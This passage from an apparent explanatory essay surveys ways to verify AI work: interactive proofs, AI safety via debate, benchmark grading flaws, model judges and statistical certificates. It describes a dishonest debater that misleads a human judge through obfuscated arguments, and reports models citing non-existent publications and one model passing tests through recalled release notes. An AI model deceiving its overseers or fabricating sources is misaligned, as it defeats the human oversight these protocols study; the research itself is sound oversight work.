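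On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended answers before the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The system accepted 77% of the answers as reliable, and 84.2% of those were correct. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, it accepted only 43%, but 97.6% of those were correct, almost 35 percentage points more than among the rejected answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test across many subjects, accepted answers were no more accurate than rejected ones for some weaker pairs of models, and sometimes less accurate.

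These are useful filters, but they are not sound in the sense that the coin-toss protocol is. In the Claude experiment, nearly one in six accepted answers was wrong. Running more rounds would not necessarily help, because the verifier may miss the same error every time. Model judges often make systematic errors like this, which are covered in the next section.

People also make mistakes as verifiers. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses what happens when a person checks a model's claim piece by piece. In one example, an organiser checks a conference schedule against a list of requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks at least one of *J* requirements, checking one at random finds a problem with probability at least 1/*J*.

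If a schedule violates only one of 200 requirements, the organiser would need 919 random checks to reduce the chance of missing the flaw to 1%, far more work than going through the list once. Suppose the organiser also misjudges 1% of checks, and one failed check is enough to reject the schedule. A perfect schedule would then pass all 919 checks only about once in 10,000 attempts. Random checks are efficient only if a false claim fails many of them, as it does after the algebra in Shamir's theorem. The organiser would do much better with an assistant who had already found the conflict and could point to it.

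### Debate before a human judge

Debate adds a second AI system to help the judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. By convention, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it.

To prove theorems about debate, researchers model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any yes-or-no question in a single step. They then treat a task as a computation that consults the oracle. Reviewing a contract, for instance, might involve thousands of questions such as "Does this clause let the tenant leave early?" The debaters predict the answers from what they have learned about people, and the judge supplies real ones. Real answers take human effort, so the aim is to need as few as possible.

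The usual single-prover theorems fail in this setting. Shamir's method evaluates the computation at values other than 0 and 1, which requires a formula, and nobody has a formula for a lawyer's judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a more basic obstacle. If a result depends on every oracle answer being correct, and the answers follow no pattern, a verifier with a single prover has to check them all.

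Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that adding a competing prover removes the obstacle. One prover, Alice, writes out her whole argument, including every judgement she expects a person to make. The other, Bob, names one step he says is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. If Alice's conclusion is false, her argument must contain a first wrong step, and Bob can find it by doing the work himself. If her argument is right, any step he names will hold up.

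The number of human judgements stays constant however long the contract is. The honest debater needs little more computation than the task requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Under further assumptions, the result extends to judges whose answers vary at random, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked their main theorem for that case in Lean.

The drawback is that Alice has to write everything down in enough detail that a careful person with unlimited patience could check it all. For a large software project, she has to explain why every piece of the code works.

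### Forty-three bits for a trillion gates

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show how little the judge can read when checking a computation made of logic gates. Each gate takes two bits and returns one. An AND gate, for example, returns 1 only if both inputs are 1.

Alice writes down the output of every gate in a circuit of *s* gates. Bob either accepts her work or names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs, which takes log₂(*s*) bits. The judge reads those bits and the gate's two inputs and output in Alice's list, a total of log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, and checks that one step.

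For *s* = 2⁴⁰, a circuit of about 1.1 trillion gates, Alice's list fills about 137 gigabytes. The judge reads only 43 bits, made up of Bob's 40-bit pointer to a gate and the three bits in Alice's list that give that gate's inputs and output. If Alice has claimed that an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 returns 1, she loses.

The same paper shows that if the right answer depends on every bit of an input of length *n*, the judge must read at least log₂(*n*) bits, or 20 for an input of a million bits. For any problem that debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log *n*.

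These bounds count the bits the judge reads but not the effort of judging them, and checking an AND gate is much easier than judging whether a clause is fair. They also assume all-powerful debaters and a circuit agreed on in advance. Reading 43 bits lets the judge determine whether Alice ran that circuit correctly, but not whether it was the right circuit for the question.

### Obfuscated arguments

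Alice can avoid writing everything out if the debate is recursive. She divides her claim into a few subclaims, Bob disputes one, she divides that one further, and so on until the disputed subclaim is simple enough for the judge to check. The debate therefore follows only one short path through a huge argument.

A dishonest Alice can divide an easy question into impossible ones. Suppose she claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can use a fast test to find out that she is wrong. She then divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. One of those subclaims must be false, but Bob can't say which without finding a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for such a large number. Both debaters know that the argument contains an error, but neither can locate it, so Bob picks a range more or less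 at random and probably loses. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose without prompting in early experiments on debate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes Bob's job from finding the false subclaim to estimating how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She earns a reward in proportion to his error, but only if she gets the direction right.

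Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and nobody knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. The subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 0.1. If she does the same at the next level, he is off by 0.01. Alice gains almost nothing, and Bob's overall estimate that one of the ten is false is still enough to defeat her original claim.

An honest Alice can win if two conditions hold. First, she must be able to answer every subclaim in her argument correctly, which rules out correct arguments that are too hard for her. Second, the argument must be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is fixed and preferably small. The available rewards grow each round, so when Bob's estimates are finally compared with the judge's answer,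 an honest Alice gains more than she lost in earlier rounds.

Neither condition is necessary for Bob to win against a false claim. If the only available argument for a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim, which is safer than accepting a false one.

Bob's protection holds only on average over a distribution of questions, and his best strategy depends on Alice's. The amount of computation he needs also includes a factor of 2³*ᑫ* for *q* subclaims, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The first version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability in terms of the wrong probabilities. Chen, Li and Xun found the error and coauthored the corrected version.

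### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

Four of the same researchers later designed a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). At each step, Bob can either dispute a subclaim or show that Alice's argument depends too heavily on a few subclaims. If he shows this, she loses at once.

In one example, a claim counts as true if most published papers support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so she has misrepresented at least 17 of her 66. Each time Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of catching her, so after 16 picks she has about a 1% chance of escaping. But if she says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets him object to the argument itself.

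The one-in-four chance corresponds to ρ = 4. If each paper's claim rests on further evidence in the same way, to a depth of *d* levels, one debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. At three levels, that probability is at least 1/64, and 293 debates reduce the chance of missing the lie to at most 1%. Checking everything would require examining 99³ items, nearly a million.

This guarantee holds for each question, not only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more dependable. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better while treating human judgement as a black box, so further progress would have to exploit some structure in how people judge.

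The new protocol does not help with some arguments. If a conclusion needs all of its *q* subclaims to be true, then ρ equals *q*, and finding a flaw takes the debaters as much work as checking every subclaim. Mathematical proofs and many contracts have this form.

Chen and colleagues reach a similar condition without a second debater. They object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which tells the truth, and that both assumptions may fail. Their single prover can convince a verifier if changing any small fraction ε of the human judgements would not change the result. The verifier then needs roughly 1/ε judgements, or about 100 when ε is 1%.

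They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks this robust, for example by putting each question to several people and taking the majority answer. This works poorly for their opening example, a long legal contract in which every passage has to be right. If the contract has 1,000 clauses, reversing half of the verdicts on one clause is enough to change the result, however many people judge each clause. Those reversed verdicts are only 0.05% of the total, so the verifier would need roughly 2,000 judgements, more than the 1,000 needed to judge each clause once.

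### Which open-ended tasks qualify

The debate theorems all make three assumptions. Everyone must accept in advance a rule for deriving the overall answer from the answers to the subclaims. The subclaims must eventually break down into questions that the judge answers correctly. Finally, either the debaters must be able to write out and check the whole argument, or its conclusion must still hold if the argument contains a few errors.

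A review of medical evidence can come close to passing all three tests. Experts may agree to accept a drug if most sound trials favour it, and they can judge the trials one at a time. A contract passes the first two tests but fails the stability part of the third, since a misplaced comma can cost millions. It therefore needs the complete written argument of doubly-efficient debate. A poem fails the first test because no rule determines its quality from the quality of its lines.

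The hospital plan introduced earlier only partly qualifies. Experts can check its budget and shift patterns, but nobody can know at the time of the debate whether the nurses will stay. Alice could instead ask whether nurses stayed at similar hospitals after similar reforms. The judge can answer that question, but the debate then depends on a rule connecting those hospitals to this one, and experts may well disagree about the rule. Li and colleagues' example of open-ended work, a research project in social science, has the same difficulty. It involves many choices with several defensible options, and requirements that nobody thought to write down.

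Treating people as an oracle creates another problem because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the debate theorems take human judgement as the definition of a correct answer. A debate that Alice wins therefore shows, at most, that the judge would have approved the plan after examining all of it. If hospital managers as a group tend to underestimate how much nurses dislike night shifts, an honest debate will reproduce their mistake. Stability protects against a few scattered errors, but not against one that affects every related question.

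Even when all the conditions hold, a won debate is an answer certificate. It supports one plan for one hospital and does not show how often the same system would produce good plans for others. The paper on prover-estimator debate does include a result about systems, that a trained Alice correctly answers nearly all questions from a distribution. But the result assumes that training has reached an equilibrium and that Alice can supply stable arguments for nearly all of those questions.

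Interaction can also reduce the work of checking a claim about a system's average score. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) have the model's owner grade a large sample of outputs while an auditor regrades a few. To detect an exaggeration of five percentage points, the auditor grades on the order of 20 outputs instead of 400, ignoring constant factors. The auditor still has to collect about 400 fresh tasks, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no amount of questioning the owner avoids this when the tasks come from the real world.

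The protocol also allows for graders who disagree, which matters for open-ended work. If the owner and the auditor might give completely different grades on 3% of tasks and agree on the rest, it can detect only exaggerations of more than six points.

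## Grading open-ended work without an answer key

When no rule separates good work from bad, people grade it with tests, written criteria, expert opinion or another AI model. Software is useful for comparing these methods because a computer can check what a program does, but not whether its maintainers would be happy with the code.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) gives an example from an open-source program that prints warnings from many places in its code. The maintainer wants every warning to go through one new function, LOG_WARNING, which adds the word "warning:" and sends the text to the standard error channel. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and the remaining lines straight to the error channel. Users see the correct text, but if someone later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first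 line of each long warning will go there.

| Grader | What someone needs to repeat the verdict | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The code, the tests and the same software environment | They check only behaviour, so this change passes |
| Rubric | The criteria and their weights, and someone to apply them | Its author may forget a flaw or rule out a good solution |
| Expert | The same expert, or enough others to average out their differences | Another expert may disagree |
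| Model judge | The exact model, instructions and settings | It may make the same mistake on every answer |

### Tests that fail good work and pass bad work

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bugs and other issues reported in 12 Python projects. A model receives the report and the code, and its fix counts as correct if it passes hidden tests taken mostly from the original human fix. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after three engineers checked each problem for unfair tests.

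Many unfair tests survived the check. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In one, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails before any test of its behaviour runs. In another, the tests cover all three reports that the human fix dealt with, but the model sees only one of them.

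The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model without inside knowledge would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Some models had inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, it recalled a project's release notes, which named a parameter that the tests required. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

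The tests also pass work that maintainers would refuse. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. After adjusting for inconsistency in the reviews, METR estimated that the maintainers would refuse about half of the changes that passed. Some of these had poor style, but others broke code elsewhere in the program or did not fix the bug.

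METR found little sign of tests rejecting good work. Maintainers reviewed fixes that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found a valid fix for only one of those issues. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, which took problems that a strong model kept failing and looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR looked for correct solutions that the tests had rejected. Anyone can rerun a test suite and get the same score, but the rerun will repeat the suite's mistakes.

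### Writing down what a maintainer wants

Cognition's FrontierCode is meant to measure whether a maintainer would accept a code change. More than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. They also wrote a rubric for each task. A change that fails any of the rubric's blocker criteria scores zero. Any other change gets a weighted sum of the criteria it meets.

Ordinary tests check behaviour, and automatic limits catch changes to unrelated files. A language model judges code quality against written instructions. Another model adapts the tests to the names a solution uses, which should prevent failures like the one over get_annotation, though this model can also make mistakes. Each author also tested the rubric, first by trying to get a deliberately wrong solution to pass and then by writing an unusual but valid one and checking whether it failed. Lu and colleagues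 report a false positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified.

On the LOG_WARNING task, Opus 4.8's change scores zero because it fails a blocker that requires every line of a long warning to go through the new function. The task description does not state this rule. FrontierCode deliberately leaves models to work out what the maintainer wants, but this blocker is a little like the unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified, which check for things the description never mentions. A human contributor would probably get a comment from the maintainer and fix the problem quickly. METR points out that models in its own study had only one attempt and no feedback, so a rejection does not show that a model cannot produce acceptable work.

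Opus 4.8 had the best score, 13.4%, on the hardest 50 tasks in the first version of FrontierCode. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the next version, which also combines hidden tests with maintainers' rubrics. Cognition kept the original tasks private so models could not train on them, which also means outsiders cannot repeat the grading.

### What expert grading gains and loses

Asking a maintainer seems better than using a rubric as a substitute for the maintainer's opinion, but one expert's refusal is still weak evidence that a change is bad. METR also gave its reviewers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and the reviewers accepted only 68% of them. The conditions were somewhat artificial, since the issues were old and the reviewers could not run the usual automatic checks.

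Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, used expert grading on work much closer to the hospital plan. They recruited 47 business professionals, who wrote 413 tasks based on real European cases, such as a staffing decision in Germany that requires consulting a works council. Two experts scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, checked it against the task author's list of 5 to 10 requirements, and ranked it against the other models' answers. An answer counted as solving the task if it averaged at least 3 on the qualities and met at least 60% of the requirements.

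The best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the tasks. Experts wrote their own answers to 33 of them and solved 92.4%. The comparison favors the experts because they had also written the tasks and the lists of requirements. They had also rewritten each task, about 30 times on average, until a smaller AI model met no more than 60% of the task's requirements. The set therefore excludes tasks that were easy for AI, but it may still include ones that were easy for people.

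The experts often disagreed. The rank correlation between two experts' orderings of the same answers was 0.34, so, ignoring ties, they ordered a given pair of answers the same way about 67% of the time. Agreement was higher on the lists of requirements, at 0.43. Averages were much more stable. The ten harshest graders and the ten most lenient produced nearly the same ranking of models, and about 150 tasks would have been enough to establish that ranking.

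Expert grading can therefore give a reliable average even when individual grades are unreliable. It also catches faults that no test covers. But the grading took more than 4,000 hours, and each additional model would take nearly 700 more at the same pace. Arnal and colleagues warn that new graders would produce somewhat different numbers, and that the original graders will become harder to bring back. The experts also judged only whether the advice looked sound, since nobody carried it out.

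DeepSeek V4 Pro, acting as a model judge, agreed with individual experts more closely than the experts agreed with each other, with correlations of about 0.5. But it exaggerated the differences between the models it graded. It gave Fable 5 an average of 4.54, compared with the experts' 4.14, and the weakest model 2.72, compared with their 3.04. Arnal and colleagues attribute the high correlation to this exaggeration, but wider gaps alone would not raise a rank correlation, which depends only on order. A more likely reason is that the judge's scores contain less random variation than a single expert's.

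### Why a model judge can at most halve the labels

A cheap, biased model judge is still useful if someone can measure its bias and correct for it. In the usual method, prediction-powered inference, the model grades a large sample of answers and experts grade a small part of it. Comparing the two sets of grades on that part gives an estimate of the model's average error. Subtracting this error from the model's average grade on the full sample gives an estimate that is right on average.

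*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how much labelling any such correction can save. In the paper's setting, tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Each answer has a true score of 0 or 1, which is expensive to obtain, and a judge's score of 0 or 1, which is almost free. The judge's scores are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are. Under these conditions, even unlimited judge scores can at most halve the number of true scores needed for a given precision.

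Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. The judge is also right 90% of the time, so it makes 100 mistakes. It is most useful if those mistakes are all false alarms, so that it flags all 100 wrong answers along with 100 right ones. The 800 answers it accepts are then all right, and experts would learn nothing more by grading them. Half of the 200 it flags are wrong, and the judge's score doesn't help identify which ones.

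A yes-or-no outcome with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Without the judge, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 per answer. With the judge, only the flagged fifth of the answers is still uncertain, so the variance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. Each true label now gives as much precision as 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 labels without the judge, so about 556 labels give the precision of 1,000. If the model fails on a fraction *f* of tasks, the same calculation gives a factor of 2(1 − *f*), which approaches 2 as failures become rare but never reaches it.

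Dorner and colleagues prove that the best possible factor for an unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the true scores and the judge's. They also prove that ρ² is at most 1/2 when the judge is no more accurate than the model. Subtracting the judge's measured bias can give a smaller factor than the best possible one. In the example, it saves nothing because the judge's error varies as much from answer to answer as the true score does. To get the factor of 1.8, the evaluator has to average the corrected estimate with the experts' average.

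Most judges will save less. If this one missed 50 wrong answers and flagged 50 correct ones, it would still be right 90% of the time, but the factor would fall to about 1.25. A judge that approved every answer would also be right 90% of the time and would save nothing. So the rate of agreement with experts that developers often report does not show how much work a judge can save.

Using the judge's scores without correction is riskier. If the answer key comes from a judge that gets 84% of multiple-choice questions right, a perfect model scores 84% and a copy of the judge scores 100%.

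Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible savings factor on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot replies. The factor exceeded 2 only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and was often well below 2, especially on MMLU. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no scores improved savings slightly, but the factor stayed below 2 for a model stronger than the judge.

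The limit does not apply when judging is much easier than doing the work. The maximum factor rises to 4 if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, and to 20 if it makes a tenth as many. Multiplying two factors to check a factorisation is an extreme case, since the check makes no mistakes and needs no expert labels.

#### Modelling the judge's mistakes

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate together with how often the judge flags right answers and misses wrong ones. In the 1,000-answer example, the judge flags every wrong answer and one in nine right ones, so it flags 20% of all answers. If the failure rate is θ, the share flagged is 1/9 + (1 − 1/9)θ. Setting this equal to 0.2 gives θ = 10%, the correct rate. But if the evaluator thinks the judge flags 15% of right answers instead of 11%, the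 estimate falls to about 6%.

A small set of expert labels gives only a rough estimate of these error rates, so Shen and colleagues restrict each rate to a range that the labels support. They find the failure rate that best fits all the data within those ranges. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. Grouping answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, roughly as much as adding 40% more labels would.

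Their method accepts a small bias in return for less random variation, so the halving theorem does not apply to it, because the theorem covers only unbiased methods. But a certificate has to limit how wrong the result can be, and a low average error does not do that. The ranges can't provide that limit on their own either, because they are meant to contain the true error rates only 75% of the time.

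### Certifying the judge

Another approach is to certify the judge itself. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, November 2026) does this for judges that label a model's responses as safe or unsafe. The certificate is an upper limit, with 95% confidence, on the share of future responses that the judge will mislabel. The paper also bounds a measure of how accurate the judge's stated probabilities are.

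A judge's score on its own training examples is normally poor evidence of how well it will grade new work, because training may have fitted the judge to those examples. PAC-Bayes bounds allow for this by adding a penalty for the judge's complexity. Lamb and colleagues keep an existing safety model fixed and train a tiny adjustment to it. Their smallest adjustment to an eight-billion-parameter model takes 80 bits, the same as ten typed characters. Only 2⁸⁰ adjustments have descriptions that short, so it would be surprising if one of them fitted thousands of examples by luck, whereas an adjustment of a million bits could easily do so.

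Suppose a judge with an 80-bit adjustment mislabels 10% of its training examples. Their formula would certify an error rate of at most about 27% if the judge were trained on 792 examples, the size of their smallest dataset, and at most about 10.7% if it were trained on 300,567, the size of their largest. Testing the finished judge on 792 fresh examples would give a limit of about 12%, but those examples would then be unavailable for training, so the PAC-Bayes certificate is most useful when labels are too scarce to set any aside.

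On the largest dataset, BeaverTails, the certified limits for five judges ranged from 16.9% to 22.6%. Adjustments trained in a standard way took up between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, so their limit was 100%, which guarantees nothing. The tiny adjustments raised the judges' error rates on test data by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points.

Each certificate covers one judge applied to one model. It holds only while the model's weights, settings, standing instructions and mix of prompts stay the same. The labelled examples must be drawn independently from that mix. The certificate also assumes the dataset's labels are correct, so it does not count mistakes that the labellers made consistently.

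These conditions limit what the certificate can show about the watched model's ability. A judge that mislabels up to 16.9% of responses could misstate the model's overall safety rate by up to 16.9 percentage points if all its mistakes went the same way. A new version of the model also invalidates the certificate, at the point when a developer would want to compare the two versions.

### Questions that nobody has answered

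All these corrections need some true labels. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had none because it used 500 unanswered questions, selected from about three million on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Each had gone without an answer for at least two years and had many votes from readers. The topics range from mathematics to identifying a half-remembered science-fiction book.

Nie and colleagues built validators from language models to screen the answers. In one validator, a model works out what question the answer seems to address and compares it with the real one, then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. The validator runs each check three times and rejects the answer if any run fails.

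Nie and colleagues measured the validators on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test with known answers. OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of the questions correctly but gave the right verdict on 65% of other models' answers. The researchers take this gap as evidence that validating is easier than answering. But a verdict has only two options, so guessing would be right half the time. When most answers are wrong, a validator can do even better by rejecting everything. In their main comparison of validators, only 65 of 500 answers were right, so rejecting all of them would have been 87% accurate, slightly better than the 85.4% achieved by the best validator, which combined o3 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

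That validator accepted 40 answers, 16 of them right, and rejected the other 49 right answers. How likely an accepted answer is to be right depends heavily on how good the answering model is. If half of all answers had been right and the validator's error rates had stayed the same, about 82% of accepted answers would have been right instead of 40%. But the error rates might change, because better models might make errors that are harder to spot.

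Answers to 144 of the unsolved questions passed validation. People were able to check 91 of these answers and found only 10 correct. A common fault was citing publications that do not exist. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) explains that a judge limited to the text it receives cannot gather missing evidence. A judge with tools could look up each publication or run a piece of code. But when the survey compared five such judges on three benchmarks, the improvements were uneven.

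The validators were also unreliable for ranking models. Four models each came first under at least one of six validators. Nie and colleagues therefore use validators only to screen answers, and rank models by the number of answers that people have confirmed.

### Answers that survive criticism

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) ask other models to identify a specific error in an answer instead of giving an overall verdict. A critic might give a counterexample to one step of a proof, which people can check without following the whole argument. An answer counts as correct if no critic produces a criticism that the adjudicators uphold. Debate protocols also rely on a specific criticism being easier to check than a whole answer, but Marro and colleagues use this difference to rank models.

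Eight models each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, 352 in all. The author of a question also had to answer it, and the question was admitted only if that answer survived criticism from all the other models. The other models then attempted the question, and its author could criticise their answers. After a short debate, a panel of models ruled on each criticism, and people decided the cases where the panel was split. This took about 90 hours of human work.

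A statistical model then gave each AI a strength and each question a difficulty. The difference between them determines the chance of a successful answer, as with chess ratings and the result of a game. The model predicted 92.2% of outcomes on questions left out of the calculation, compared with 64.6% for always predicting the more common outcome. The AIs' strengths had rank correlations of between 0.82 and 0.85 with their scores on three mathematics competitions. Rankings barely changed when weak models such as GPT-3.5 replaced the human adjudicators, which suggests that checking a specific criticism is much easier than answering the question.

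#### Whether "not refuted" can mean "correct"

Some wrong answers survived. Marro and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, compare pairs of surviving answers to the same question, and 4.23% of the pairs contradicted each other. At least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. The rate was 14–18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs from leading models. The lower rate is encouraging, but two answers can agree and both be wrong, especially if the models learned the same mistake from similar training data.

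A correct answer can also fail if critics object that it is too obscure to check within the time allowed and adjudicators agree. For example, a correct proof can fail because a step is badly explained.

Surviving criticism is stronger evidence that an answer is right when critics catch more errors. Suppose 70% of answers are right and all of those survive. If critics catch 90% of the wrong ones, about 96% of surviving answers are right. If they catch only half, the figure falls to 82%. An organiser could estimate the catch rate by planting answers with known errors, although planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Without such an estimate, an evaluator knows only that these critics failed to refute the answer within their budget. Marro and colleagues make the same point and suggest repeating the test as stronger critics appear.

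The method also depends on wrong answers containing errors that someone can point to and check. Marro and colleagues tested it only on mathematics and warn against extending it to areas such as policy analysis without evidence that errors there have this form. The main risk in the hospital plan is that nurses will resign, which is not an error of this kind.

Even an undisputed fault may not show that a piece of work is wrong. In the LOG_WARNING change, a critic could point to the exact lines that bypass the new function, but whether that makes the change wrong depends on what the maintainer is willing to accept.

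## Statistical certificates from random samples of tasks

An evaluator can turn grades for single pieces of work into a system certificate if the tasks are a random sample. The evaluator fixes a task distribution, draws tasks from it independently, and marks the system's work on each as a pass or a fail. The evaluator then calculates the lowest success rate that is reasonably compatible with the results.

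### What a perfect record certifies

Suppose a system passes all ten tasks in its sample. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of this result is *p*¹⁰, which is about 35% when *p* is 90% and about 0.1% when *p* is 50%. The Clopper–Pearson method, which dates from 1934, sets the lower bound on *p* at the value where this probability is 5%. Solving *p*¹⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.74, so the evaluator can certify with 95% confidence that the system succeeds on at least 74% of tasks from the distribution sampled.

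If the system passes all *n* tasks, the limit is 0.05^(1/*n*). If it fails some, the limit is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a 5% probability. In a small sample, one failure lowers the limit greatly.

| Tasks in the sample | Certified success rate if all pass | If all but one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 3 | 37% | 14% |
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
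| 30 | 90% | 85% |
| 100 | 97% | 95% |
| 300 | 99% | 98% |

The 95% refers to soundness, meaning that a system with a true success rate below 74% has less than a 5% chance of passing all ten tasks. This protection disappears if a developer can repeat the audit and publish only the best result. With 20 fresh samples of ten tasks each, a system with a 74% success rate has about a 64% chance of at least one perfect record.

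Completeness requires a larger sample. In the earlier example of a coding system claimed to fix at least 80% of bugs, 14 fixes in 14 attempts would certify the claim. But a system that really fixes 85% of bugs would fix all 14 only about 10% of the time. To have an 80% chance of certifying that system, the evaluator needs between 350 and 400 bugs, because the sample has to be large enough to distinguish 85% from 80%.

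Many published evaluations use a simpler error bar based on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that this error bar has zero width when a system passes every task, so ten passes in ten tasks would imply a success rate of exactly 100%. In their simulations, nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions.

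Clopper–Pearson's caution is worth having in a certificate, although Bowyer and colleagues consider it excessive and prefer two other methods. One of these, the Wilson interval, gives a one-sided 95% lower limit of about 79% after ten passes in ten. A system with a true pass rate of 78% would get that record 8% of the time, so the chance of a false certificate would exceed the stated 5%.

### Tasks that take days

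The limit depends on the number of tasks, not their length or difficulty. Perfectly completing three projects that each take a week certifies a success rate of only 37%. Certifying 99% takes 299 tasks with no failures. Even if the AI works quickly, people still have to write the tasks and find a way to grade them. FrontierCode's maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, and at that pace 299 tasks would take one person about six years.

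Existing collections contain few long tasks. The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes people when the model succeeds at it half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of these take people eight hours or longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that none takes more than 30 hours, and that the mix of tasks alone often makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

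The results for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, an older model, show how little a few long tasks can establish. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model's time horizon. The collection had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

If the 19 tasks were a random sample, 14 passes would certify a success rate of at least 52% when several attempts are allowed, and four passes would certify a rate of at least 8% when dependable work is required. However, METR did not draw the tasks at random from a defined class of work, so neither figure certifies anything about long software tasks in general.

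### Writing the distribution as a program

Most evaluations have no stated task distribution. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for specifying one. A Lumos program starts with a graph, a set of items joined by links. In a medical graph, for example, links might record that metoprolol treats hypertension but is unsuitable for people with asthma. The program picks an item at random, using probabilities set by the programmer, and moves to a linked one. It then inserts both into a template to make a prompt, perhaps asking whether the drug suits a patient with that illness. A judge marks the model's response, and after a fixed number of runs Lumos calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval.

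A program can also generate whole conversations. In one example, it asks three related questions in a row, includes the earlier exchanges in each new prompt, and records a pass only if the judge finds all three replies safe. The conversation counts as one draw because each reply can influence the next, so counting the replies separately would exaggerate the evidence. The same mistake is easy to make with reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. If a model gets all 300 questions right on 30 passages, but always gets all or none of a passage's questions right, the evidence supports a lower limit of 90% on its accuracy, not 99%.

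Lumos also requires every run to start from the same state. The judge must start a fresh session each time, with no stored replies, and must treat the same input the same way throughout.

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, on driving scenes. They certified that it responds safely at most 10% of the time to scenes with a right turn in the rain. Certifying a failure uses the same calculation as certifying a success, but with an upper limit on the success rate. The limit applies only to scenes that the program generates, which may not resemble the rainy right turns that drivers meet. Still, outsiders can read the program and object to it, which they couldn't do if nobody had written the distribution down.

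### Exact limits for each prompt
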